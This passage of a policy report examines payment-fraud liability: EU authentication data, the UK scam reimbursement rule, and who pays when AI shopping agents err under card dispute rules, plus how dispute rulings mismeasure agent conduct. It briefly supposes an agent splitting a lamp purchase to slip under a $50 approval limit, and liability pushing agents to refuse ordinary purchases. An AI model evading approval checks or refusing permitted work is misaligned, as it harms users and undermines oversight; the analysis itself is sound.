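| To merchants inside the area | +25.5% | −16% | −33% |
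| To merchants outside it | +21.6% | +6% | −13% |

The fraud rate fell for both groups, so something other than the European rules was probably helping. But it fell much further where the rules applied, which supports the ECB's view. Travel restrictions may have changed the mix of purchases differently in the two groups, so the difference is not a precise estimate of the rules' effect.

Later figures show a similar pattern. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the ECB, compares card payments with and without authentication. In 2024, the fraud rate for payments within the EEA was twice as high without authentication as with it. The rate for payments outside the EEA was 17 times the rate for domestic ones. Authentication cannot explain all of that difference, because even authenticated payments had much more fraud outside the EEA than inside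 it.

Selection distorts these comparisons too. Authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB think this is because firms authenticate the riskiest transfers and exempt safe ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

The EBA (2025) warns that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or trick real customers into approving a payment themselves. In 2024, firms classed 26% of the remote card payments they did not authenticate as outside the law's scope. These payments had some of the highest fraud rates, at 0.16% to 0.18%, and the EBA and ECB want to investigate whether firms classed them correctly.

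When a fraudster tricks a customer into making a payment, the loss can shift to the customer because the bank can argue that the customer authorised it. In 2024, customers bore 38% of fraud losses on cards but about 85% on bank transfers. Their share of card losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that countries may interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently. If a bank or court treats every successful authentication as proof of consent, stronger authentication can shift losses to the customers it was supposed to protect.

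### The UK's reimbursement rule, 2024

The United Kingdom took the opposite approach to "authorised push payment" scams, in which a fraudster deceives a customer into approving a bank transfer. Customers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Since 7 October 2024, the customer's bank or payment firm has generally had to refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money pays half of the refund.

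The firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored the required standard of caution. Neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes over the quality or delivery of goods.

The largest change was for receiving firms, which provide the accounts fraudsters use to collect the money and had usually paid nothing. Some sending firms had already followed a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at most other firms.

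Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, covers the rule's first year. The consultancy collected data from 23 firms, surveyed firms and conducted 25 interviews. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams from October 2024 to September 2025, adjusting for a summer peak. Because victims can take months to notice a scam, the consultancy counted only losses reported within six months.

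Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Fraud fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred, so the drop was not only due to people sending less money. Victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The firms' total refund bill stayed about the same because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. During this period, some firms also introduced a service that checks the recipient's name, although the largest banks already had it. Frontier therefore relies on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%.

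Some of that difference would probably have appeared without the rule. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve by chance, and these firms had more basic controls left to add. But chance is unlikely to explain it all, because the worst firms started with 25 to 40 times the rate of the best. Interviews support the link with liability. One firm outside the voluntary code said the rule had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

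Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The PSR went further in its announcement and attributed the drop of nearly 35,000 scams a year to the rule.

The regulator had also begun publishing the largest banks' fraud and refund figures in October 2023. Frontier found little sign that publication changed how firms fought fraud or led customers to switch banks. Firms mostly used the figures to compare themselves with competitors. The two policies overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate, but the finding suggests that paying for losses was a stronger incentive than disclosing them.

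There is better evidence of displacement here than in the US case. Losses to international transfer scams, which the rule does not cover, had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. They then rose from £21 million to £60 million a year by 2025. This matters for the overall result:

| Annual effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
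| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net effect | −4 to +8 |

Frontier still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because scams would have increased without the rule. That is plausible, given the growth of online payments and of AI tools for deceiving people, but nobody has measured how large the increase would have been.

Splitting the refund equally also weakens each firm's incentive to prevent fraud. If a £60 check would prevent a £100 loss, neither firm gains by paying for it alone, because each would save only £50. Investigations may suffer from a similar problem. Some of those Frontier consulted suggested that larger firms may be less willing to investigate low-value claims, even when smaller receiving firms would prefer to investigate further before refunding. The split makes sense only if each firm can do something the other cannot, such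 as warning the victim or closing the fraudster's account.

Online platforms pay nothing under the rule, although 69% of scams begin on them. These scams account for 30% of losses by value. A platform that removes a fake advertisement may prevent hundreds of scams at once, so the party that can prevent some frauds at the lowest cost may not be a payment firm.

Closer checks also inconvenienced customers, mainly those making higher-risk payments. Frontier found no clear sign that people used bank transfers less, but did not put a value on the delays. Before the rule began, the PSR had estimated that they would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. The higher figure would cancel most or all of the £17 million to £29 million benefit that Frontier calculated before allowing for unreported and international scams.

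### Do people take less care when someone else pays?

People may take fewer precautions once they know they will get their money back, which economists call moral hazard. The PSR (2026) found no indication that customers were significantly less cautious in the first 18 months of the UK rule. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam.

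These figures are only weakly reassuring. Firms told Frontier that the standard of caution was hard to enforce and that they suspected some claims were false but could not prove it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. Protection cannot make people careless if they don't know it exists, so its effect on caution will be easier to test if awareness grows.

Calabresi's approach allows the loss to be split between the customer and the firm. A small deduction from the reimbursement gives the customer some reason to be careful, while leaving most of the loss with the firm, which can do more to prevent it. The UK's £100 deduction works this way, as does the $50 for which US credit cardholders can be liable, unless the network or issuer waives it.

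### Placing the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake

These cases all involve an outside criminal, but there may be none when an AI agent buys the wrong lamp or promises an impossible delivery date. The figures are therefore no basis for predicting how much agents would improve if their developers or operators had to pay for the losses. It still matters who could prevent a loss most cheaply, but that depends on the mistake.

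| Party | What it could prevent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Faults that appear wherever the model is in use, such as inventing delivery dates | May never hear about the dispute |
| Operator | Poor stock data or loose spending limits | May be too small to pay |
| User | Vague instructions or careless approvals | Cannot inspect how the agent works |
| Merchant | Misleading listings | Does not choose the buyer's agent |

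The operator is usually the best party to hold liable first. It decides what the agent can do and is the easiest party to find, and its contract with the developer could let it recover money if the model caused the loss. If the operator is too small to pay, a bond or money in escrow could cover the loss.

If operators bore all fraud losses, faults that are expensive to fix but common to many operators would go unfixed. Suppose a $10,000 improvement to a model would save each of 1,000 operators $100. No operator would pay for it alone. A developer that bore 20% of the losses would save $20,000, enough to justify the improvement. But it would learn about the disputes only if operators reported them.

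Making the developer bear the full cost of every loss could produce a new kind of false decline. If the developer earned 2 cents each time an agent bought an $80 lamp, it would lose money on any purchase with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of going wrong. The easiest solution would be to make the agent refuse those purchases. A cap on the developer's share of losses would weaken that incentive, and regulators would need to count refused tasks as well as failed ones.

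Liability for an agent's purchases could depend on a specific safeguard, as it does under the chip rule. For example, a developer could provide a function that asks the user to approve any purchase above $50 and records the answer. If the operator switched the function off, the operator would pay for an unwanted lamp. If the function failed or the developer never provided it, the developer would pay. If the user approved an accurate description of the lamp, the user would pay.

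This works only for safeguards that an outsider can check. It is easy to check whether a terminal reads chips, but much harder to prove that a model "took reasonable care". Gaps in the safeguards would matter too, as they did with magnetic stripes. For example, an agent might avoid the $50 limit by buying a lampshade and a base separately for $40 each. A recorded approval should not always settle who pays, because the agent may have described the lamp misleadingly. Otherwise users could bear most of the losses, as European bank customers do when fraudsters trick them into approving transfers.

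Operators might also move purchases to payment methods that the rule does not cover. A regulator could check for this by tracking losses across cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency together. It could also apply the rule to a randomly chosen group of operators a year before the rest, which would provide the control group that the UK evaluation lacked.

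## AI agents' purchases under card dispute rules in 2026

An AI agent can buy the wrong thing for its user even when the product is exactly what the merchant advertised. Card rules handle this kind of mistake badly because they divide losses among the cardholder, the merchant and their two banks. The agent's operator is usually none of these, so a chargeback cannot shift the loss to it.

Agents became widely available before they made many purchases. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, said in April 2026 that there had probably been no more purchases by agents than press releases about them (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). By October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its Dots agents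 to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots agents can make purchases through accounts the user connects.

### A $390 flight

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight under $400. The agent books a non-refundable one for $390 and pays with the user's Visa credit card. Two weeks later the user's plans change, the airline refuses a refund, and the user complains to the card issuer.

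The issuer has to fit this complaint into a category written for human buyers. Visa's April 2024 rulebook has no category for an agent's mistake. Vendors of chargeback software say that the networks still have no dispute code for one, but that is the vendors' account and not a statement by Visa or Mastercard. The choice of category largely determines who loses the money:

| Reading | Argument for it | Who bears the $390 |
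|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The user never agreed to a non-refundable ticket | Usually the airline, or the issuer if the payment passed a 3-D Secure check |
| Not as described | The ticket lacks the refund right that the user asked for | The user, if the airline described the fare correctly |
| Valid | The user gave the agent the card, and the airline sold what it advertised | The user, unless someone else agrees to pay |

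Under the first reading, an airline is penalised even though it did nothing wrong. The issuer would file a fraud report as well as a dispute, so one ticket could add two events to the airline's Visa ratio. The airline would also find the dispute harder to contest than usual, because an agent may buy from its operator's servers rather than from a device the cardholder has used before.

The dispute category that seems closest to the user's complaint is "not as described", which Visa tests by comparing the ticket with the merchant's description. The airline can show that its page said "non-refundable". The user would have a better case if the airline's data had wrongly labelled the fare refundable. If the operator were also the merchant, as when a travel company sells tickets in its own name, its assurances to the user would count as the merchant's description, and the user could seek a chargeback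 based on them.

The airline's charge to the user is probably valid, in which case the user would have to bring a claim against the operator outside the card system. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by a trade group for retail banks, reports that participants at its 2025 symposium doubted many people would do this for small sums. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and most online services use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group.

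### Actual and apparent authority

Whether a charge was unauthorised depends partly on agency law, which governs people who act for others. Actual authority is what the user has allowed the agent to do, and it can be express or implied. In Davis Wright Tremaine's examples, an order for two concert tickets at up to $400 each gives express authority, while an instruction to order the usual groceries every Sunday gives the agent implied authority to make some of the choices.

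The user's instruction expressly limited the agent to refundable tickets, so the agent exceeded its actual authority. If the user had asked only for "a flight under $400", the agent would probably have had implied authority to choose a refundable or nonrefundable fare.

Apparent authority protects the seller by binding the user to a purchase if the user's own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to make it. Here the user gave the agent a working card and the passenger's details, and the airline never saw the word "refundable". The agent could therefore have apparent authority without actual authority. If the agent were human, the user would normally be bound by the purchase but could seek compensation from the agent.

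This gives merchants a reason to avoid receiving users' instructions. If the airline received the user's instruction at checkout, it could no longer reasonably believe that the agent was free to buy a non-refundable ticket, so its defence would be weaker. Network rules could remove this incentive by requiring merchants to check the instruction wherever one is available.

Whether software can be an agent in the legal sense is also unsettled. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, requires the agent to consent to act for someone. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that this assumes the agent is a person or a business. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems.

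A court could treat the operator as the user's legal agent and the software as the operator's tool. The operator would then owe the user loyalty, obedience and care, and would generally need the user's informed consent to earn a commission for selling non-refundable fares. Alternatively, a court could treat the software as the user's own tool. The booking would then be more like a mistake on a web form, which would weaken the user's claim that someone else exceeded their authority.

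The airline can also rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software on both sides to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Most states have adopted the act, but New York has not.

### Credit cards and debit cards

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability at $50 only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. In the flight case, the issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority, and the cap would not apply if that argument succeeded.

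The issuer could also point to any benefit the user received. In *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), a Connecticut court held that a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account could not claim unauthorised use, because he had benefited. A user who took the flight would face a similar objection.

Debit cards are riskier for the consumer. Regulation E's limits on liability may not apply if the consumer gave a card or its credentials to someone who then exceeded the consumer's instructions. The consumer can be liable for everything that person spends until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The bank does not need to show that the airline reasonably trusted the agent.

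If giving card details to an AI agent falls under this exception, a debit user could be legally liable for the full $390. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unresolved whether the exception applies and what happens if someone hijacks the agent. The networks' zero-liability promises do not resolve these questions, because they also cover only unauthorised payments.

Users could have even less protection when an agent pays outside the card networks. Some technology companies are building payment systems for agents that do this, including some that use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. An agent told to save money might choose one of these systems to avoid card fees. The user could then have no chargeback rights, and it is unclear how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments.

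### Banks' rules for agents

Large US banks began restricting agents in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported six days later that four of the largest banks turned away agents that used a customer's login. The banks let outside agents see account information but not move money on their own. These controls were incomplete, since Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts.

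An agent can shop without logging in to the bank if the user gives it the card number. JPMorgan was blocking these purchases too by 13 November, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Stripe offers a single-use virtual card as a workaround. Merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept.

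JPMorgan has not ruled out all purchases by agents. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank was discussing with technology companies how their agents could use Chase cards. Both policies make sense if the bank mainly objects to agents it cannot identify. When an agent types in a customer's card number, the payment can look like the customer's own. If the customer disputes it, the bank may record an ordinary complaint against the merchant, with no sign that an agent was involved.

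### What the payment companies promise

American Express has gone furthest by promising to cover some agents' errors itself. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply to its US credit cards when:

- the agent is on the company's register and uses its developer kit;
- the agent has sent American Express an instruction that the cardholder confirmed;
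- the purchase departs from that instruction; and
- the cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where possible.

The flight would probably qualify, because anyone can check whether a ticket is refundable. The user would get back the $390 and any other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. But American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" flight. It announced the protection in April 2026 as a future benefit, before it had finished the specification for registering agents.

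Unlike most card networks, American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can refund the user without recovering the money from another bank. Gebb told Kubinec that agents would improve and that confident customers would spend more through the network. A spokesperson also predicted fewer disputes, because only verified agents would receive payment credentials. The company cannot correct a faulty model, but it reserves the right to suspend or limit purchases by agents, which gives it power over operators much like an acquirer's power over merchants.

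PayPal has kept its existing approach. Its seller protection depends on what happened in the transaction, regardless of whether a person or an AI agent made the purchase. Sellers need the same proof of delivery and face the same deadlines. This works well for a missing parcel, because who ordered it doesn't affect whether it arrived. It is less helpful for the flight, where the airline delivered what it sold and the dispute is about what happened on the buyer's side.

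Visa and Mastercard concentrate on controls before the purchase. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced a payment feature with spending limits, approval steps and a list of approved merchants (Fortune, 2026). *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 17 September Mastercard launched a virtual card that an agent can use without asking the user each time. Cardholders can cap spending on the card, restrict it to certain shops or require approval.

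Only the user or software checking the fare's refund terms would have caught the mistake. A $400 cap or a list of approved airlines would not have stopped the $390 ticket.

Mastercard told Sataua that purchases by agents would have the same protections as other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible for a wrong purchase, the company pointed to its system for recording the cardholder's instructions but did not say who would pay if an agent went outside them.

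### Signed records of the user's instructions

That system, called Verifiable Intent, records who authorised the agent to shop and what it could buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides this evidence into two records called mandates. The Intent Mandate contains the user's instruction, which can include a price limit, preferred merchants and whether the purchase must be refundable. The Cart Mandate records the purchase, which either the user approves or the agent makes within those limits.

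AP2 protects the mandates with digital signatures. The signer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the code and that the text hasn't changed since.

For the flight, the Intent Mandate would require a refundable ticket under $400, and the Cart Mandate would list a non-refundable one at $390. Software could compare the two and stop the payment before a dispute arose. If the payment went through anyway, the mismatch would be strong evidence that the agent made a mistake.

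But a signature proves only what someone signed. The agent may write the Intent Mandate itself by summarising a conversation, and the user may sign the summary without noticing that the word "refundable" is missing. The same $390 booking can therefore have several causes:

| What went wrong | What the signed records show | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored "refundable" | The instruction and the purchase conflict | Operator |
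| The agent left "refundable" out of the mandate | The purchase matches the incomplete instruction | Mainly the operator, though only the original conversation reveals the error |
| The user approved a ticket clearly marked non-refundable | The user's approval of that fare | User |
| The airline's data wrongly listed the fare as refundable | The purchase appears to match, but the airline's fare terms contradict it | Airline |

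These schemes also have to establish which agent made the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives agents credentials that banks can check during a payment, and Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a cardholder's account. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two networks were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Verifying an agent's identity would let a network count each agent's mistakes, though it would not prevent a mistake like the flight.

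### Who can see the evidence

Five records could help explain the flight, but in an ordinary card payment no single party has all of them.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's request for a refundable flight | User and operator |
| Limits | The $400 cap and any restrictions on merchants | Operator, and the issuer or network if the card enforces them |
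| Agent's log | The fares it found and the steps it took | Operator, and perhaps the model's developer |
| Receipt | The price, the flight and the refund terms | Airline, user and probably operator |
| Ruling | The type of dispute and who keeps the money | The two banks, which inform the user and the airline |

The issuer makes the first decision with some of the weakest evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The airline has the fare terms but not the shopper's conversation with the agent. The agent's operator has the most useful evidence, but it is not a party to the dispute and may have no reason to volunteer proof of its agent's mistake.

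The American Express design would give the issuer much more evidence. The issuer would receive the confirmed instruction and could compare it with the contents of the shopping cart if the merchant supplied them. Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that sharing the cart was optional for merchants and would help smooth out disputes. The airline would have more reason to share it if the fare terms supported its case than if its own listing was wrong.

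The full log might include the user's emails, calendar and other purchases, so giving it to every party would expose too much. To resolve the flight dispute, the adjudicator mainly needs the signed instruction, the terms the airline displayed, the ticket and any approval. The adjudicator would need the relevant part of the conversation only if the user said the signed instruction was incomplete.

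The ruling may not reach the agent's operator, because the chargeback process has no step for sending it there. If the issuer absorbs the $390 to keep a customer happy, the operator may never learn that its agent booked the wrong ticket.

### Who should pay

At a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. This fits the argument for placing losses on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. The proposal is simpler to apply to products like Muse and Dots than to many other agents, because the same company develops the model and operates the agent.

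The cost could be large relative to what providers earn. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout feature charged merchants 4% of each sale, which they considered too expensive, according to Fortune. On the $390 ticket, that fee would be $15.60, so one full refund would use up the fees from 25 bookings. A provider that had to refund more than 4% of such bookings would lose money even before its other costs.

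Providers could respond by making their agents more accurate or by asking users to approve every purchase. Meta's Muse already asks for final approval of each purchase. Many shoppers may welcome this. In research commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of fashion shoppers surveyed in the US and UK said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. But a user's approval should protect the provider only if the approval screen makes any problem with the purchase obvious.

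Companies have tried to limit their liability through contracts. Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya said in June 2026 that liability was "wide open" and that companies were negotiating it one by one (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Two users with the same faulty booking could therefore get different results, depending on contracts they have never seen.

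Merchants may end up paying even when those contracts protect them. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, told the same panel that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would still complain to Gap and expect a refund. Ben Leventhal, whose company runs a restaurant rewards programme, expected merchants to bear the fraud risk for now, as they do for most online purchases. Many merchants may prefer to block agents until they can prove that a purchase was authorised.

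Banks worry that customers will turn to them first. The Consumer Bankers Association expects banks to handle more enquiries and disputes as agents make more purchases. It considers new federal legislation unlikely in the short term and possibly unnecessary, and suggests private network rules that would also bind AI developers and merchants. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published their own principles for purchases by agents.

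FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, warned in *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) that uneven treatment of payment errors could leave consumers to absorb losses. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the bankers' symposium, but the white paper does not attribute views to them because of the symposium's confidentiality rules. In June 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, said she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

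Card networks could put the attorney's proposal into practice through their private rules. A network could require every registered operator to accept a separate "agent error" claim and to keep money available to pay it. In the flight case, the issuer would refund the user and collect the $390 from the operator, while the airline would keep its payment and avoid a fraud report. The operator would have 30 days to reply with the signed instruction and any approval. Because the claim would name the agent, the network could also calculate an error rate for each operator.

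## What dispute rulings reveal and miss about conduct

An error rate for each operator would be only as accurate as the rulings used to calculate it. The calculation uses rulings to label past actions as good or bad. A ruling against the operator labels the agent's action as bad, and every other action usually counts as good by default. Both labels can be wrong, and some of the mistakes are much easier to correct than others.

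### A million purchases

Suppose AI agents make 1,000,000 purchases and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are harmful, meaning that the agent made a mistake that cost its user money. Users dispute 30% of the harmful purchases, and adjudicators uphold 80% of those disputes. Users also dispute 0.2% of the 995,000 harmless purchases, and adjudicators wrongly uphold 40% of those disputes. The rates are invented, but they make it possible to count the mistakes:

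Harmful purchases with an upheld dispute: 5,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 1,200

Harmless purchases with an upheld dispute: 995,000 × 0.002 × 0.40 = 796

| Outcome | Purchases | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld dispute | 1,996 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Rejected dispute | 1,494 | 300 | 20% |
| No dispute | 996,510 | 3,500 | 0.35% |

Adjudicators uphold 1,996 disputes, about 60% of them correctly. Of the 5,000 harmful purchases, 3,800 (76%) never lead to an upheld dispute. If adjudicators made no mistakes, every upheld dispute would be justified, but 70% of the harmful purchases would still be missing from the rulings because nobody disputed them.

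Rulings contain a lot of information about conduct. A purchase picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, compared with 60% if a dispute over it was upheld and still 20% if the dispute was rejected. An operator that wins a dispute has therefore not proved that its agent behaved well.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge these labels. They are correct for 99.54% of purchases, but labeling every purchase harmless would be correct for 99.5%.

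### Labels that arrive late

Disputes can arrive months after a purchase, so a recent purchase with no dispute may still get one. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft handled this delay in its online sales. Microsoft's database marked each purchase as not fraudulent by default and changed the mark only if a chargeback arrived.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, measured the delay at Ant International. They took payments from April and May 2026 and counted the chargebacks that had arrived by late October:

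| Days since payment | Share of observed chargebacks recorded |
|---|---|
| 30 | 64% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 90 | 94% |
| 120 | 99% |

The shares exclude chargebacks that had not yet arrived, although almost five months had passed since even the latest payments. Rulings take longer to arrive than chargebacks.

Chargeback delays make new agents look better than old ones. Suppose an operator switches to a new model that makes as many mistakes as the old one. When the new model's first purchases are 30 days old, they will have produced only 64% of their eventual chargebacks. If the operator compares them with purchases from six months earlier, it will see about 36% fewer chargebacks and may credit the new model.

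Waiting 120 days avoids most of this error, but by then the operator may have replaced the model again. Li and colleagues faced the same choice in fraud control, where old data missed recent changes and recent data was misleading because some labels hadn't arrived. They combined the two and estimated what the recent data would look like with complete labels.

A simple version of this correction is:

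expected chargebacks = chargebacks so far ÷ share that normally arrives by this age

If 64% of chargebacks arrive within 30 days and 320 have arrived by then, the estimated total is 320 ÷ 0.64 = 500. This works only if the delay stays the same. At Ant International, 65.4% of April's chargebacks arrived within 30 days, compared with 63.0% of May's. Using April's figure to estimate May's total would have made the estimate about 4% too low.

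The error could be much larger for a new kind of purchase. If an agent starts booking flights six months ahead, a user who asked for a refundable ticket may not discover that the agent bought a nonrefundable one until the trip is canceled. Data on how long users take to notice mistakes in grocery orders would not help estimate that delay.

### Silence is missing data

Most of the missing harm in the example comes from users who never complain. A user may not notice that the agent paid $390 for a flight that another site sold for $340. A user who does notice may decide that $50 is not worth an afternoon of phone calls, or may get the money back directly from the merchant. In each case, the dispute record is the same as if the agent had made no mistake.

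*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) reports a large gap between recorded and estimated fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. The study used a real case of credit card fraud to test a method for detecting groups of fraudulent accounts. Police records, which were incomplete, identified only 17% of the flagged accounts as fraudulent. After a manual check of flagged accounts without police labels, the study estimated that the true figure was at least 87%. Treating the unlabelled accounts as innocent would have made the method appear wrong about five times out of six.

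The result shows how missing labels can make a good detector look bad. It does not mean that most unlabelled accounts are fraudulent, because these accounts were already suspicious. A program that monitors AI agents could also look worse than it is. Suppose it flags 4,000 of the million purchases and 3,000 of them really are harmful. If users dispute flagged purchases at the usual rates, only about 720 of those 3,000 will have an upheld dispute. Judged by the rulings, the program would seem to be right about 18% of the time instead of 75%, and an operator might switch it off.

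In *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Tittelfitz (2023), working at Amazon, studied how undetected fraud inflates a detector's measured false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags. When a detector correctly flags fraud that was labeled legitimate, it appears to have made a mistake. In his experiments, the measured rate was as much as 190% too high.

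The number of complaints also depends on who the users are. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) starts from the idea that people differ in how burdensome they find going to court, and that individuals vary more in this than companies do. In data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than companies and won less often. This fits the theory that some individuals pursue weak claims because they find litigation less burdensome, although individuals and companies also bring different kinds of cases.

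Differences in complaint rates can hide differences in conduct. Suppose a second group of agents also makes 1,000,000 purchases but harms users twice as often, in 1% of purchases. Its users are busier and dispute only 15% of the harmful purchases. With the other rates unchanged, adjudicators uphold 1,992 disputes, four fewer than for the first group. A regulator comparing the groups by upheld disputes would rate them about the same.

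### Purchases that never took place

A user cannot charge back a purchase that the agent refused to make. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. If an agent avoids an unfamiliar shop, no ruling will show whether that shop would have delivered.

Suppose a safety filter blocks 2,000 of 100,000 attempted purchases, and 300 of the 98,000 it allows turn out to be harmful. For simplicity, assume that all 300 are discovered. Because the blocked purchases might all have been harmless or all harmful, the harm rate without the filter could have been anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The dispute record cannot narrow that range, so it cannot show how many of the blocked purchases were harmful.

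Han and colleagues tested a new fraud model on payments to small and medium-sized merchants. Because "blocked transactions cannot produce chargebacks", they spent the first eight weeks, from June to August 2026, randomly assigning payments to three models that scored them without blocking any. They then tracked which payments led to fraud reports or chargebacks. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained 30% of these, compared with 7% for the company's existing model.

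They let the models act on their scores only after this. From August to October, the new model's chargeback rate, measured by value, was 28% lower than the existing model's (95% confidence interval: 11% to 42%). Some of these payments were only 11 days old when the count ended, so many chargebacks had not arrived yet. Random assignment reduces this problem because the models handled payments of similar ages, but some of it would remain if one model was better at blocking the kinds of fraud that cardholders report quickly.

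An operator could estimate how many blocked purchases would have been harmful by letting a small random sample through its filter. In the example, it could allow 5% of the 2,000 blocked purchases, or 100. If 40 of those 100 proved harmful, the operator could estimate that about 40% of the 2,000, or 800, would have been harmful. The operator should refund the losses from the 40 harmful purchases, and it should not run such a test if a refund could not repair the harm.

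Blocking can also change in response to the labels. Li and colleagues observed that when reports of fraud rose, banks and Microsoft's human reviewers approved fewer purchases. Chargebacks could then fall because approval was stricter, even if thieves were trying just as hard. Something similar could happen with agents if their operators tightened spending limits after every bad month.

### Which disputes reach a ruling

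Many disputes end without a ruling because one side gives up or the two sides settle. The standard theory of which disputes continue to a ruling comes from research on lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the cases that reach judgment are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) set out the model and four decades of corrections to it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

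The model places each dispute at a point y on a number line. For an AI agent, y could measure how far the agent departed from its instructions. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above the legal standard, y\*, and the defendant wins otherwise. Both sides know y\*, but each estimates y with a normally distributed error that has standard deviation σ.

From these estimates, the plaintiff calculates a probability Pp that the plaintiff will win, and the defendant calculates its own probability Pd of the same event. Let J be the amount at stake. The plaintiff will accept any settlement that beats what it expects from a trial after costs. The defendant will pay anything up to what it expects to lose. No settlement satisfies both if:

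Pp − Pd > (C − S) ÷ J

A dispute goes to judgment when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant, given the two sides' combined costs of a trial (C) and of settling (S).

Disagreement of this size is most likely in close cases. If the plaintiff's estimate of y falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff puts their own chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, those chances would be about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. The two sides would disagree about the facts as much as before, but both would expect the defendant to win.

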